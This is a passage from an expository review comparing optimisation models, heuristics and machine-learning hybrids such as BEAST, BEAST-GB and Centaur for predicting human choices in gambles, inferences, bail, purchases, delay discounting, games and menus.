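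Other problems suit heuristics. In the second experiment of a 2018 study by Thorsten Pachur and colleagues, equiprobable and two other heuristics predicted reasonably well. Some problems in that experiment asked people to accept or reject an even chance of winning or losing. The outcomes of such a gamble are equally likely, as equiprobable assumes, so it gives the same answer as expected value without any multiplication. Pachur and colleagues doubt that the three heuristics would predict as well for randomly generated gambles.

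A model that ranks low on average can still describe some people well. Many of the models were the best predictor for at least 2% of people.

### Combining the models

Because different models suited different people, He and colleagues tried averaging the models' predictions. Averaging helps when models make different mistakes. Suppose one model gives the chosen options in two problems probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.9. Each model has a Brier score of 0.25. Their average gives each chosen option a probability of 0.6, so it predicts both choices correctly and has a better Brier score of 0.16.

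He and colleagues built five such "crowds". One weighted all the models equally. The other four gave more weight to models that had done well on the training data, and each had a lower average error than any single model. One of these four, the contribution crowd, weighted each model by how much the crowd's log-loss on the training data would worsen without it. The next table shows the share of people whose choices a crowd predicted better than the best single model did.

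| Crowd | Gains: prediction error | Gains: log-loss | Gains and losses: prediction error | Gains and losses: log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models equally | 44% | 22% | 53% | 65% |
| Ten best models in training | 54% | 65% | 58% | 80% |
| Contribution crowd | 49% | 72% | 58% | 88% |

The crowds' advantage is large for log-loss and small for prediction error. Combining models mainly improves the predicted probabilities and changes few predictions about which option a person will choose.

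Using one good model for everyone predicted choices better than using each person's best-fitting model from training, because with 50 to 150 choices per person, a model often fits best by chance. For a researcher who suspects that some people use heuristics and others weigh everything, averaging over several models is therefore safer than assigning each person a model and forecasting from it.

He and colleagues also removed one mechanism at a time from the contribution crowd. Its errors rose substantially without the models that transform amounts, and rose less without the models that transform probabilities. Removing any other mechanism made no clear difference, apparently because combinations of the remaining models could reproduce what thresholds or regret had added. The crowd therefore predicted about as well without any model that uses a threshold, but this does not show that people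 never use thresholds.

### How BEAST works

This comparison left out BEAST and other models that need simulation to make predictions, because they are hard to fit. Erev, Ert and colleagues (2017), in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, developed BEAST to predict choices across a wide range of situations with a single model. These situations include gambles with many outcomes, gambles with unknown probabilities, and choices that people repeat after seeing the results.

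The idea behind the model is that people treat a new choice like past situations that seem similar, and use strategies that worked there. If the situation seems like one in which an opponent could influence the result, they look at the worst outcome. If stated probabilities have proved unreliable, they ignore them. BEAST does not simulate this matching of situations in detail. It approximates the result with four "sampling tools", which are ways of imagining an outcome:

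- Unbiased: draw an outcome according to the stated probabilities.
- Uniform: draw an outcome as if all were equally likely.
- Contingent pessimism: take the worst outcome, provided that the worst outcomes of the two options meet certain conditions.
- Sign: draw an outcome according to the stated probabilities, but register only whether it is a gain, a loss or zero.

For a choice between two described gambles, A and B, the model has four steps:

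1. Subtract the expected value of B from that of A.
2. Pick a tool at random and use it to imagine one outcome of A and one of B. Repeat this a few times, picking a tool afresh each time.
3. Average the imagined outcomes of each gamble and subtract B's average from A's.
4. Add the two differences and a random error. Choose A if the total is above zero, and B if it is below.

The model links the imagined outcomes of A and B by luck, so a person who imagines a good result for one tends to imagine a good result for the other. This makes the model sensitive to regret, because in each draw the person compares what they would get from one gamble with what they would have got from the other. The random error disappears when one gamble dominates the other.

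*Beyond analytic bounds* (Agassi and Plonsky, 2024) lists four free parameters for this version: the largest possible random error, the largest number of draws, the range of a threshold in the pessimism tool, and how often people use the three biased tools instead of the unbiased one. To represent differences between people, the model draws each person's values at random from the ranges that these parameters define.

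A choice between 1 shekel for sure and an even chance of 2 shekels or nothing shows how the tools work. The expected values are equal, so step 1 contributes nothing. Suppose a person makes one draw, has a tiny random error, and uses the unbiased tool half the time and each biased tool one-sixth of the time.

| Tool | How often the person uses it | Chance of taking the gamble with this tool | Contribution |
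|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1/2 | 50% | 25.0% |
| Uniform | 1/6 | 50% | 8.3% |
| Contingent pessimism | 1/6 | 0% | 0% |
| Sign | 1/6 | 25% | 4.2% |

The sign tool gives 25% because half the time the gamble yields nothing, which is worse than a sure gain. The other half of the time both options yield a gain, so the tiny error determines the choice. The model therefore predicts that about 38% of such people will take the gamble. When Erev and colleagues offered this choice, people took the gamble 35% of the time.

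Adding 1 shekel to every outcome makes the choice one between 2 for sure and an even chance of 3 or 1. Both options now guarantee a gain, so the sign tool no longer favours the sure amount. The prediction rises to 42%, or higher for people whose pessimism tool no longer applies because the worst outcomes are closer in proportion. The observed rate in the experiment was 41%. The parameter values were chosen for easy arithmetic, so the match shows only that the mechanism can produce numbers of the right size.

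BEAST has no weighting function, but it can also produce the behaviour that CPT explains with its curves. For example, a person who uses the uniform tool on a 1% chance of 100 imagines winning in half the draws. Across many people, this looks as if everyone had given the 1% too much weight. But the same person may also miss the 100 entirely when they draw a small sample.

### The two prediction competitions

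The 2015 competition grew out of an attempt to reproduce 14 known anomalies in one experiment. Erev and colleagues defined a space of problems with 11 dimensions, such as the amounts, the probabilities, whether people knew the probabilities and whether they saw the results of earlier choices. They gave 125 students 30 problems from this space, with 25 choices per problem and real money at stake. In each problem, the students saw no results during the first five choices, then saw the results of both options after every choice.

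All 14 anomalies appeared, but most were weaker than in the original studies. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem, 80% of people had preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the amounts were 3 and 4 shekels, people took the sure amount in 58% of first choices. Experience also reversed some effects. Given a choice between a sure 1 and a 5% chance of 20, people took the gamble 39% of the time before they saw any results and 29% of the time by the end. They therefore seemed to give rare events too little weight, whereas CPT assumes they give them too much.

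The anomalies were also almost unrelated across people. CPT explains both the overweighting of rare events and the Allais paradox by the shape of its weighting function, so people who show one should tend to show the other, yet the correlation between the two was 0.0008. Measures based on a few noisy choices understate real correlations, but a shared cause should usually produce a higher correlation than this.

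Erev and colleagues then tested 60 randomly selected problems, built BEAST from all 90, and published the data and the model. They invited other researchers to do better on 60 new problems. Nobody saw the results for these before the deadline, so models could not be tuned to them. Of the 25 submissions, three were versions of prospect theory, 14 resembled BEAST and seven relied mainly on statistical methods. The 12 highest-ranked were all versions of BEAST, and Doron Cohen and Oded Cohen submitted the winner. Agassi and Plonsky report that the best version of CPT had 1.87 times BEAST's error.

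*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the main track of the second competition, held in 2018. Models trained on 210 problems had to predict the choices of new people on another 60. Twenty teams submitted a model. The organisers expressed each model's accuracy as its equivalent number of observations (ENO). An ENO of 10 means that the model predicts the next person's choice about as well as the average choice of ten other people does. The error of such an average is inversely proportional to the number of people in it, so a model with half the error of another has about twice the ENO.

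The winner, with an ENO of 23.7, combined BEAST with gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A behavioural model based heavily on BEAST and without any machine learning came second with 22.7, and the difference was not statistically significant. The only submission that used no behavioural theory came 16th with 15.2.

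Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with older models on choices between gambles with known probabilities, made before any feedback, which are the choices the older models were meant for. They fitted the older models to 182 problems and predicted the share of people choosing each option in 48 others. They then gave each model's predictions to a random forest, along with a description of the problem.

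| Model | Squared error alone | ENO alone | Squared error within a random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.010 | 15.2 | 0.009 |
| CPT with random error | 0.020 | 7.2 | 0.019 |
| CPT without random error | 0.141 | 1.0 | 0.023 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.043 | 3.2 | 0.031 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.238 | 0.6 | 0.038 |

Decision by sampling is a model in which people judge an amount by its rank among amounts they remember. An error of 0.010 means that BEAST's predictions of the share were typically off by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the better version of CPT.

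Much of the priority heuristic's very large error arises because it has no choice rule that allows for random error. If 60% of people choose the option that a rule predicts, predicting 100% gives a squared error of 0.16, while an uninformative prediction of 50% gives 0.01. CPT's error fell from 0.141 to 0.020 once it allowed for random error. The last column is fairer to the heuristic, because the random forest can learn that usually only, say, 65% of people choose the option a rule predicts. The heuristic still came last there, behind even the version of CPT without random error.

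BEAST had some advantages. Its developers chose the space of problems and had studied 90 of them while building the model. They also fitted it to more data than the other models, including choices after feedback. The test problems were new, so BEAST could not have been fitted to them, but they came from the kind of environment it was designed for.

### Why the comparisons disagreed

The competitions and the study by He and colleagues differed in almost every important decision.

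| | He and colleagues | Prediction competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Which models entered | 58 published models that can be fitted without simulation | Anything that researchers submitted |
| Problems | Mostly made by hand, at most two outcomes | Randomly selected test problems, some with many outcomes, unknown probabilities or feedback |
| What the models predicted | Choices by known people | Shares among new people |

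To find out which differences mattered, Agassi and Plonsky repeated the analysis by He and colleagues with BEAST included. They found that four of the 19 data sets were unusable. In three, all from one experiment in the 2018 study by Pachur and colleagues, the problem numbers in the raw data did not match those in the original study, which distorted the models' scores. In the fourth, from one of Stewart's studies, many problems appeared twice in the same session, so some problems were in both the training data and the test data. Agassi and Plonsky recalculated all the scores on the other 15 data sets, which contain 1,565 problems. The heuristics' good result in one experiment came from the same 2018 study, so researchers should check it against the corrected data before relying on it.

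Agassi and Plonsky also built a more flexible version called AdaBEAST. To save parameters, the original uses all three biased tools equally often and always gives the difference in expected values the same weight as the mental sample. In AdaBEAST, how often people use each tool is estimated from the data, and the expected values are dropped. Most people draw only a few imagined outcomes, but some draw many. Someone who makes many unbiased draws will behave almost as if they had calculated the expected value. AdaBEAST has five free parameters.

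For known people, CPT with Prelec's weighting function still came first. AdaBEAST came fifth on problems with gains and losses and tenth on problems with only gains, where its deficit was just marginally significant. The original BEAST did reasonably well on problems with gains and losses but poorly on those with only gains.

The ranking changed when Agassi and Plonsky looked at each data set separately. BEAST's poor results on gains came mainly from Stewart's studies, which used sets of problems designed to shift people's choices in predictable ways. Only two data sets consisted entirely of randomly selected problems, and AdaBEAST beat all 58 other models in both. However, these data sets include only 90 people, and one comes from the group that developed BEAST. Agassi and Plonsky also designed AdaBEAST for this comparison, so the result needs to be tested on new data.

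The ranking also changed in a second analysis, in which Agassi and Plonsky predicted each person's choices by averaging a model's predictions for everyone else in the same data set. On problems with gains and losses, BEAST and AdaBEAST were both among the top three. AdaBEAST's gap to CPT in squared error fell from 0.0054 to 0.0016 and was no longer significant. On gains, salience theory, in which people give more weight to outcomes that contrast strongly with the alternative, did best, but AdaBEAST was not significantly worse.

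Both changes are consistent with the view that CPT succeeds partly because it is flexible. When researchers fit it to one person in one experiment, its parameters can capture both that person's habits and the effects of the particular set of problems. This helps CPT predict the person's choices on the remaining problems in that experiment, but it helps less in predicting the choices of someone new, whose habits are unknown.

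### A model that belongs to neither kind

BEAST has features of both kinds of model. Like an optimisation model, it gives each option a number and picks the option with the higher number, and it has parameters that researchers fit to data. But its biased tools closely resemble heuristics. The uniform tool treats outcomes the way the equiprobable rule does, and the pessimism tool resembles minimax, with conditions similar to those in the priority heuristic. The sign tool resembles a rule that looks only at the chances of gaining and losing. On any one draw, a person who uses one of these tools ignores some of the information.

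When Agassi and Plonsky fitted AdaBEAST, people used the unbiased tool for an average of 52% of draws on problems with gains and losses and 37% on problems with only gains. The heuristic-like tools accounted for the remaining 48% and 63%. AdaBEAST also has no term for expected value, so it is closer to a heuristic than the original BEAST, although it has one more free parameter.

Erev and colleagues say that BEAST assumes neither subjective weighting functions nor "cognitive shortcuts". Whether it assumes shortcuts depends on what counts as one. Someone who imagines three outcomes and takes the option with the better average skips most of the calculation that CPT requires. But in the original version of BEAST, they also somehow estimate both expected values, which involves the multiplying and adding that the priority heuristic avoids.

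Counting BEAST's victories for either side would be misleading. They show that a model can predict well without transforming amounts or probabilities, which the results of He and colleagues had seemed to rule out. They also suggest a more modest role for heuristics. Rules that predict poorly when a model assumes everyone always follows them may predict well when it assumes people follow them some of the time. A comparison can avoid the problem of labels by reporting how many parameters each model fits and which information it ignores.

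### Adding behavioural theory to machine learning

A flexible machine-learning method can in principle learn any regularity, but only with enough data. With 210 training problems, it is unlikely to learn that people care about the worst outcome or about avoiding losses. The winning hybrid of 2018 received this knowledge as 13 quantities based on the mechanisms in BEAST and as BEAST's own prediction. When Plonsky and colleagues removed either the quantities or the prediction, the hybrid predicted less well. The full hybrid's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with BEAST's, so the machine learning mostly made small corrections to a theory that already predicted well.

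Larger data sets might make theory unnecessary, and earlier work moved in that direction. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) used BEAST as a stand-in for current theory to give neural networks a better starting point. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) then ran the largest experiment on risky choice to that date and trained neural networks on the results. They constrained the networks so that they could still be read as psychological theories.

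Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) have since tested the hybrid, under the name BEAST-GB, on two large data sets in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*. It predicted more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. Theory therefore still helped when data were plentiful, even where BEAST alone predicted badly. The hybrid's corrections also pointed to ways of improving BEAST itself.

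### Predictions for new settings

A forecaster usually has data from one setting and needs predictions for another. In a study by Andrews and colleagues, CPT's predictions transferred to new gambles more reliably than a random forest's. The study measured certainty equivalents and did not include BEAST or any hybrid of theory and machine learning.

Plonsky and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison. BEAST-GB predicted choices in experiments it was not trained on better than "direct empirical generalization", which uses the behaviour observed in one experiment as the forecast for another. This standard is hard to beat because observed behaviour includes everything that people did, even what no theory explains. A model can still beat it because observed choices also reflect noise and features of the original experiment that do not recur. This result and those of Andrews and colleagues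 suggest that a method trained on one set of gambles is most likely to fail elsewhere when it contains no theory.

That advice may apply only when people see the amounts and probabilities as numbers. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) described the options in words, for instance as appealing for their consistency but unable to offer surprisingly high rewards. Machine-learning models without behavioural theory predicted these choices better than models that included BEAST, probably because BEAST needs numbers and converting the words into numbers adds errors. Many everyday choices are more like these, as when a phone owner knows only that screens break "quite often".

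### Centaur and its critics

Language models can take a description in words as input without recoding it. Marcel Binz and colleagues used this ability in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They built Centaur by further training an existing language model on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The collection covers far more than gambles. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also generalised to new cover stories, changes to the structure of a task and entirely new domains.

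In comparisons of optimisation models with heuristics, Centaur is most useful as a benchmark. If it predicts a set of choices much better than both CPT and a heuristic, both fail to capture something predictable in those choices. Centaur's predictions alone do not show what is missing, because they come from a very large network rather than a few steps or parameters that a researcher can inspect.

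Heise interviewed outside researchers about the model for its news report *Study*. Clemens Stachl called the model state of the art and its method extremely solid. The researchers also pointed out that its success is so far limited to laboratory experiments and does not yet carry over to complex everyday situations. One of them, Langer, asked whether an accuracy of 64% in some cases can really count as good.

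How much room 64% leaves for improvement depends on the number of options and on how often people change their answers. With two options, guessing gives 50%, and 64% would usually leave room for improvement. With four options, guessing gives 25%, and 64% could be close to the limit if people are inconsistent.

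## Predicting inferences, purchases, choices over time and moves in games

Most experiments on gambles show people all the amounts and probabilities, so people save little by ignoring some of them. In other choices, getting information takes money or effort, and people can save both by stopping their search early. Researchers have compared optimisation and heuristic models on several choices of this kind. Some researchers present a heuristic as the method people use, and others as a tool for forecasting what people will do.

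### Inferences from cues

An inference has a right answer that the person doesn't know, such as which of two companies' shares will do better. People can draw on cues, which are facts that point to one option or the other. A cue's validity is how often it points to the right option when it distinguishes the two at all. Psychologists have proposed several methods that people might use:

- Take-the-best: look up the cues in order of validity, stop at the first one on which the options differ, and choose the option it favours.
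- Weighted adding: multiply each cue's value by its validity, add up the results for each option, and choose the higher total.
- Tallying: choose the option that more cues favour.

*Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (Newell and Shanks, 2003) used four yes-or-no cues with validities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.69. Suppose company A has a "yes" only on the best cue and company B has a "yes" on the other three. A person who follows take-the-best chooses A after checking one cue. Weighted adding predicts B, because B's validities total 2.14 and A's total 0.80. Such conflicts are rare, and Newell and Shanks count only eight of the 120 possible pairs in which take-the-best leads to the wrong company.

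Many more people follow take-the-best when information is expensive. In Bröder's (2000) experiments, reported in *Assessing the empirical validity of the "Take-The-Best" heuristic*, people played stockbrokers who could buy up to four cues before each choice. Newell and Shanks report that Bröder classified 65% of them as users of take-the-best when cues were expensive, and about 15% when cues were cheap or free. Bröder told people how valid each cue was and let them buy cues only in order of validity, which made take-the-best easier to follow.

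Newell and Shanks let people buy cues in any order, at 1 penny each. When a correct answer paid 5 pence, people bought an average of 1.36 cues per choice, and they kept buying in 15% of cases after finding a cue that could decide the choice. When it paid 10 pence, they bought 2.54 cues and kept buying in 64% of cases. Only one of the 16 people behaved entirely as take-the-best predicts. The others guessed without buying anything, bought too much or never learned which cues were best.

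Newell and Shanks removed these obstacles in two later experiments. In the first they told people the order of the cues, and in the second they also made the better company win every time. In the second experiment, 11 of 24 people bought cues in the right order and rarely bought more than they needed. Newell and Shanks report 75%, but that figure covers only the 16 people who knew and followed the order, one of whom guessed in most choices. Eleven of the 24 made the choice that take-the-best predicts in all eight pairs where that choice is wrong. Only two people did so when the same pairs appeared on paper with every cue visible.

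Stopping early made financial sense in that experiment. Over 120 choices, take-the-best would earn about £3.50, while buying one cue more than necessary would earn £2.49. Some people still bought all four cues, although doing so every time would earn £1.20, less than the £3.00 expected from guessing.

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn from experience which strategy pays. In their theory, each strategy has an expectancy, and a person uses it with a probability equal to its share of the total. The starting expectancy of strategy *i* is

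*q*<sub>*i*</sub> = *r* × *w* × β<sub>*i*</sub>

where *r* is the payoff for a correct answer, *w* sets how slowly the person learns, and β<sub>*i*</sub> is the person's initial preference for the strategy. Whatever the strategy earns is then added to its expectancy.

In *The importance of learning when making inferences*, Rieskamp (2008) fitted this theory to an experiment in which 24 people could buy up to six cues at 1 penny each and earned 7 pence for a correct answer. Anyone who bought all six could keep at most 1 penny, while guessing earned 3.5 pence on average. Even so, the average initial preference was 0.59 for weighted adding and 0.41 for take-the-best. With the average *w* of 18, the starting expectancies are about 74 for weighted adding and 52 for take-the-best. If a person uses take-the-best successfully ten times, buying two cues each time, its expectancy rises by 50 and the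 probability of using it rises from 41% to 58%. The original researchers classified 11 people as using take-the-best by the end of the experiment and nine as weighing more evidence.

Which model predicts best can therefore depend on whether a researcher scores early or late choices. A model that lets people switch strategies also has more free parameters. Rieskamp estimated three for each person, whereas take-the-best alone has none.

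When cues are free and visible, weighted adding usually predicts better, and a recent study has improved on it. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that write theories as programs, design experiments to distinguish between them and run the experiments online. The system started from take-the-best and weighted adding. After ten experiments with 250 people, its best theory was weighted adding with each validity raised to a power. Jagadish and colleagues then tested this theory on an older experiment that the system had not used, which had four cues with validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

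| Model | Mean squared error in predicted shares |
|---|---|
| Weighted adding with a power | 0.038 |
| Weighted adding | 0.054 |
| Take-the-best | 0.076 |
| Tallying | 0.078 |

Depending on the power, this model can match the choices of each of the other three. At 0, all cues count equally, as in tallying, and at 1 the model is ordinary weighted adding. At 5, with these validities, each cue outweighs all the weaker ones together, so the model makes the same choices as take-the-best. By estimating the power, a researcher can measure how strongly people favour the best cues without first classifying each person by strategy.

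In a second series, the cues were ratings on a scale, and the winning model gave each extra point less weight than the one before. Jagadish and colleagues tested this on 100 new people. In 58% of the relevant choices, they preferred an advantage at the low end of the scale, such as 1 against 0, to an equal advantage at the high end, such as 5 against 4. Take-the-best and tallying cannot explain this preference because they ignore the size of differences.

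### Bail decisions in London courts

The psychologist Mandeep Dhami observed several hundred bail hearings in two London courts for a study published in 2003. The law told magistrates which facts to consider but not how to combine them. *Decoding human behavior with big data?* (Katsikopoulos and Canellas, 2022) describes how Dhami compared weighted adding of 25 features of each case with simple rules that used three. Dhami calibrated the models on half of the cases, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with different splits. The simple rules predicted 89% of the unseen decisions, compared with 79% for weighted adding.

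One rule was to oppose bail unless the prosecution accepted it and neither the police nor an earlier court had imposed conditions. Dhami offered such rules as descriptions of how magistrates decide, although magistrates said they followed due process, which requires a thorough look at the evidence. Gigerenzer has suggested that magistrates use the simpler method to avoid blame. They risk blame if they release someone who then offends, but nobody can show that a person they jailed would have behaved well.

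The ten-point gap is good evidence against a model that weighs 25 features, but it doesn't rule out that magistrates add up the evidence. A model that gives one point for each of the three facts that favours bail, and grants bail at three points, makes the same decisions as the rule. A fairer comparison would include a weighted-adding model that uses the same three facts. These facts are also the judgments of other officials, who may have already weighed the rest of the evidence, so magistrates who follow them could be relying on their detailed assessment.

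### What consumers buy

Marketing researchers usually predict product choices with an additive model, in which each feature of a product is worth a certain number of points to the buyer. In a lexicographic model, buyers instead rank features by importance and consider them in that order. Someone buying a phone might first look for a low price and then compare cameras only among the cheap phones, so a good camera could not make up for a high price.

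Michael Yee and colleagues (2007), in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, compared a lexicographic model with additive models on 339 people's judgments of smartphones and 201 people's judgments of computers. They fitted each model to a person's answers in one task and used it to predict that person's answers in another. The lexicographic model predicted at least as well as the additive ones for most people in each group. Yee and colleagues presented the lexicographic model as a description of how buyers decide.

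"At least as well" includes ties, so the result supports the lexicographic model without showing that it was clearly better. This model was also far from parameter-free, because Yee and colleagues estimated each person's order of features from the data, and ten features can be put in more than 3.6 million orders. An additive model can reproduce the choices implied by any of these orders if its weights fall steeply enough, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. The researchers therefore also tested additive models with weights limited to prevent this.

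Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim (2008), in *Instant Customer Base Analysis*, compared two ways to judge which customers are still active. Shops that sell without contracts have to guess this because customers can leave without telling them. Managers often use a recency rule, which counts customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for a set time, such as nine months. The alternative was the Pareto/NBD model, which is fitted to data and assumes that customers buy at random at their own rates until they drop out. Its four parameters describe how purchase and dropout rates vary between customers.

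The recency rule and the fitted model can classify the same customer differently. Someone who used to buy every week but has bought nothing for three months is still active under the rule, but the model would probably classify them as inactive. Someone who buys about once a year and last bought ten months ago is inactive under the rule, but may well be active under the model.

| Business | Recency rule: customers classified correctly | Pareto/NBD model |
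|---|---|---|
| Clothing retailer | 83% | 75% |
| Airline | 77% | 74% |
| Online CD shop | 77% | 77% |

The recency rule did as well as the fitted model or better in all three businesses, even though it ignores how often a customer used to buy. The fitted model was better at predicting total future purchases across all customers, which a yes-or-no rule isn't designed to predict. Managers chose the length of the gap from experience, so a business without such experience would have to estimate it. Managers use the recency rule only as a forecasting tool.

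### Money sooner or later

Discounting models give each payment a value that falls with the delay. In exponential discounting, an amount *x* after a delay *t* is worth *x*δ<sup>*t*</sup>, with δ below 1. In hyperbolic discounting it is worth *x* / (1 + *kt*), so the value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The person chooses the payment with the higher value.

Keith Ericson and colleagues (2015), in *Money Earlier or Later?*, proposed that people instead compare the two payments directly. Suppose the choice is between £100 in 10 days and £120 in 30 days. The later payment is £20 larger, which is 18% of the average amount. It also takes 20 days longer, which is 100% of the average delay. In their model, the person weighs up these four differences:

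P(later) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*D*</sup>), where *D* = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>(£20) + *b*<sub>2</sub>(18%) + *b*<sub>3</sub>(20 days) + *b*<sub>4</sub>(100%)

Ericson and colleagues collected choices from about 940 people online. In cross-validation, their model predicted held-out choices better than exponential and hyperbolic discounting did. They called the model a heuristic and offered it as an account of how people choose.

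The label is doubtful because the model uses both amounts and both delays and adds up the weighted differences. It also has five fitted parameters, while exponential discounting with a logit rule has two. The finding supports the idea that people compare payments directly, but it is not evidence that they ignore information or that models with fewer parameters predict better.

Dirk Wulff and Wouter van den Bos (2018), in *Modeling Choices in Delay Discounting*, objected that the comparison used one set of parameters fitted to everybody. They argued that the heuristic model's lead does not carry over to models of individuals. To see why this matters, suppose half of a group discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 0.001 per day and the other half with *k* = 0.05. Only the first half will wait 30 days for £120 instead of taking £100 now. Raising the later payment to £150 doesn't change who waits,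 so the share who wait stays at 50%.

Hyperbolic discounting with a single *k* and a logit rule cannot reproduce these shares, because £150 is worth more than £120 at any *k*. It therefore fits the group badly even though it describes every member perfectly. A model with more weights can more easily approximate the group's choices, even if it describes none of the members. A good fit to the group may be enough to forecast what new people will choose, but a claim about how people choose needs to be tested on individuals.

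### Moves in games

In a game, each player's result depends on what the other does. In the game below, one player picks A or B and the other picks C or D at the same time. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 3 | 2, 9 |
| B | 4, 3 | 5, 4 |

The classical optimisation model is the Nash equilibrium, in which each player makes the best reply to what the other actually does. Here D gives the column player a higher payoff whatever the row player does, and B is the best reply to D, so the equilibrium is B and D.

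Level-*k* models assume that people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player picks at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player by choosing the row with the higher average payoff, which is A (5 against 4.5 for B). A level-2 player expects the other to reason at level 1 and pick D, and so chooses B. Level-1 play applies the equiprobable rule for gambles to a game. It is a heuristic in the sense used here because the player ignores half the numbers in the table. Researchers usually combine it with a logit choice rule, which adds a fitted error parameter.

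In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) generated 2,416 games of this size and recorded 93,460 choices by people who got no feedback between games. They measured completeness on a scale from 0% (random guessing) to 100% (a neural network trained on the same data).

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
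| Level 1 with logit error and dislike of risk | 82% |
| Level 2, with error that varies from game to game | 96% |
| As above, with the level of reasoning also varying | 97% |

The simple level-1 model predicts far better than equilibrium, partly because it has fitted error and risk parameters, which the standard equilibrium model lacks. Most of what it misses is variation in error, because people choose less consistently in some games than in others. In the last two models, a neural network estimates this variation from each game's payoffs. Zhu and colleagues found that people also took longer and felt less certain in games that their index rated as more complex.

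In other data, predicting moves depends more on modelling how people reason about their opponent. *ElementaryNet* (2025) describes a neural network that cannot reason strategically. The network alone predicted people's moves poorly in games from 12 earlier studies. When it supplied the starting point for a model of step-by-step reasoning, it predicted about as well as a leading unrestricted network. The accuracy of a rule like level 1 therefore depends on whether thinking about the other player helps in the games tested.

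Huang and Golman (2024), in *The collective wisdom of behavioral game theory*, predicted how people would play a new game from their choices in other games. They used three datasets, with 48, 147 and 166 people who each played 12 or 20 games. They fitted seven models to each person's choices in all games but one, predicted that person's choice in the remaining game, and repeated this for every game. A weighted average of the models had a lower error than any single model in all three datasets, although the difference from the best single model was not significant in every comparison.

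The dual accumulator model got about half of the weight or more. In this model, a player imagines one of the opponent's possible moves, adds up what each reply would earn, then does the same from the opponent's side, and repeats this many times. Like BEAST, it replaces a full calculation with a sample of imagined outcomes. The Nash equilibrium got no weight. One model predicted worse than random guessing in one set of data but still got about a fifth of the weight there, because its errors differed from those of the others. Huang and Golman offer the average as a way to forecast moves, which doesn't require assuming that a player combines seven theories.

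### Choices from menus of sure options

Suppose a shopper picks phone X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, but picks X when all three are on offer. No single ranking explains these choices. Akgün and Gerasimou show how two models with a second stage can:

- Shortlisting: the shopper first rejects Z whenever Y is available, and then ranks what remains as Z, X, Y.
- Limited attention: the shopper ranks the phones as X, Y, Z but overlooks X when the only other phone is Z.

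Both models describe the shopper's own method of choosing, and both include choice by a single ranking as a special case. Akgün and Gerasimou used constraint programming, a way of searching huge numbers of possibilities by ruling out whole groups at once, to find every ranking and pattern of attention that fits a person's choices. Even with only four options, a limited-attention model allows about 630 million combinations of ranking and attention pattern.

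Akgün and Gerasimou applied this method to Paola Manzini's two online experiments on knitwear. A single ranking perfectly fitted the choices of 70% of people in one experiment and 50% in the other. For most of the rest, limited attention fitted perfectly and shortlisting did not. But limited attention also fits many random choices, as shown by its score of zero on Selten's measure in the poncho experiment. This was partly because people never chose from sets of three ponchos, so the data could not contradict the model's assumptions about attention in those sets.

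A separate attention model, called overwhelming choice, assumes that anyone who notices an option in a large set also notices it when some other options are removed. It fitted 62% of the inconsistent people in each experiment. For the ponchos it fitted only 21% of random choosers, which gave it the highest score on Selten's difference.

Akgün and Gerasimou also tested a simpler explanation, that people have one ranking and make a few mistakes. They counted a person as fitting it only if random choices would rarely fit as closely, which allowed one mistake in 11 choices for the dresses and two in 16 for the ponchos. A single ranking accounts for 68% of the inconsistent people in the dress experiment and 80% in the poncho experiment. Including those who made no mistakes, it accounts for about nine in ten people in each experiment. The limited-attention model did not pass this test for anyone,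 because random choices fit it too easily.

All of these figures measure how well the models fit known choices. A test of prediction would use a person's choices from some menus to predict their choices from the rest. The model with one ranking should do well on this test because it usually leaves only one or two possible rankings for each person. The limited attention model leaves many possible explanations, which can imply different choices from new menus.

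### Simple rules against big-data algorithms

Katsikopoulos and Canellas argue that complex algorithms do not consistently predict human behaviour better than simple rules. They also say that the algorithms have done worse at predicting elections and bail decisions and at profiling criminals. Their evidence that the two perform about equally well is stronger than their evidence that the algorithms do worse.

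The broadest comparison covers 64 classification tasks. Simple decision trees and tallying each had an average error of 20.9%, against 20.4% for CART, a method from 1984 that builds a larger decision tree. CART was more accurate than the simple rules on easy tasks but less accurate on hard ones. Newer methods combine hundreds of trees and usually predict better than a single tree, so the simple rules may not match them.

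The individual cases vary in strength:

- Elections: Lichtman's 13 statements pointed to Trump in 2016, while the forecaster Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance. A forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right will see the less likely candidate win in about two of every seven such elections, so one result says little. Lichtman's method was also meant to predict the popular vote, which Trump lost.
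- Criminal profiling: 215 people guessed where serial murderers lived from maps of their crimes. Those who had learned a simple rule, such as looking inside a circle drawn around the two crimes farthest apart, did about as well as specialised software. The difference was not statistically significant, so this is a tie.
- Bail: Dhami's simple rules won clearly, but against weighted adding and not against a big-data algorithm.
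- Flu: a forecast of doctor visits that used only the latest official figure was more accurate than Google Flu Trends, which drew on vast numbers of searches. This is the best support for the review's argument, because a simple rule beat a real big-data system at its own task.

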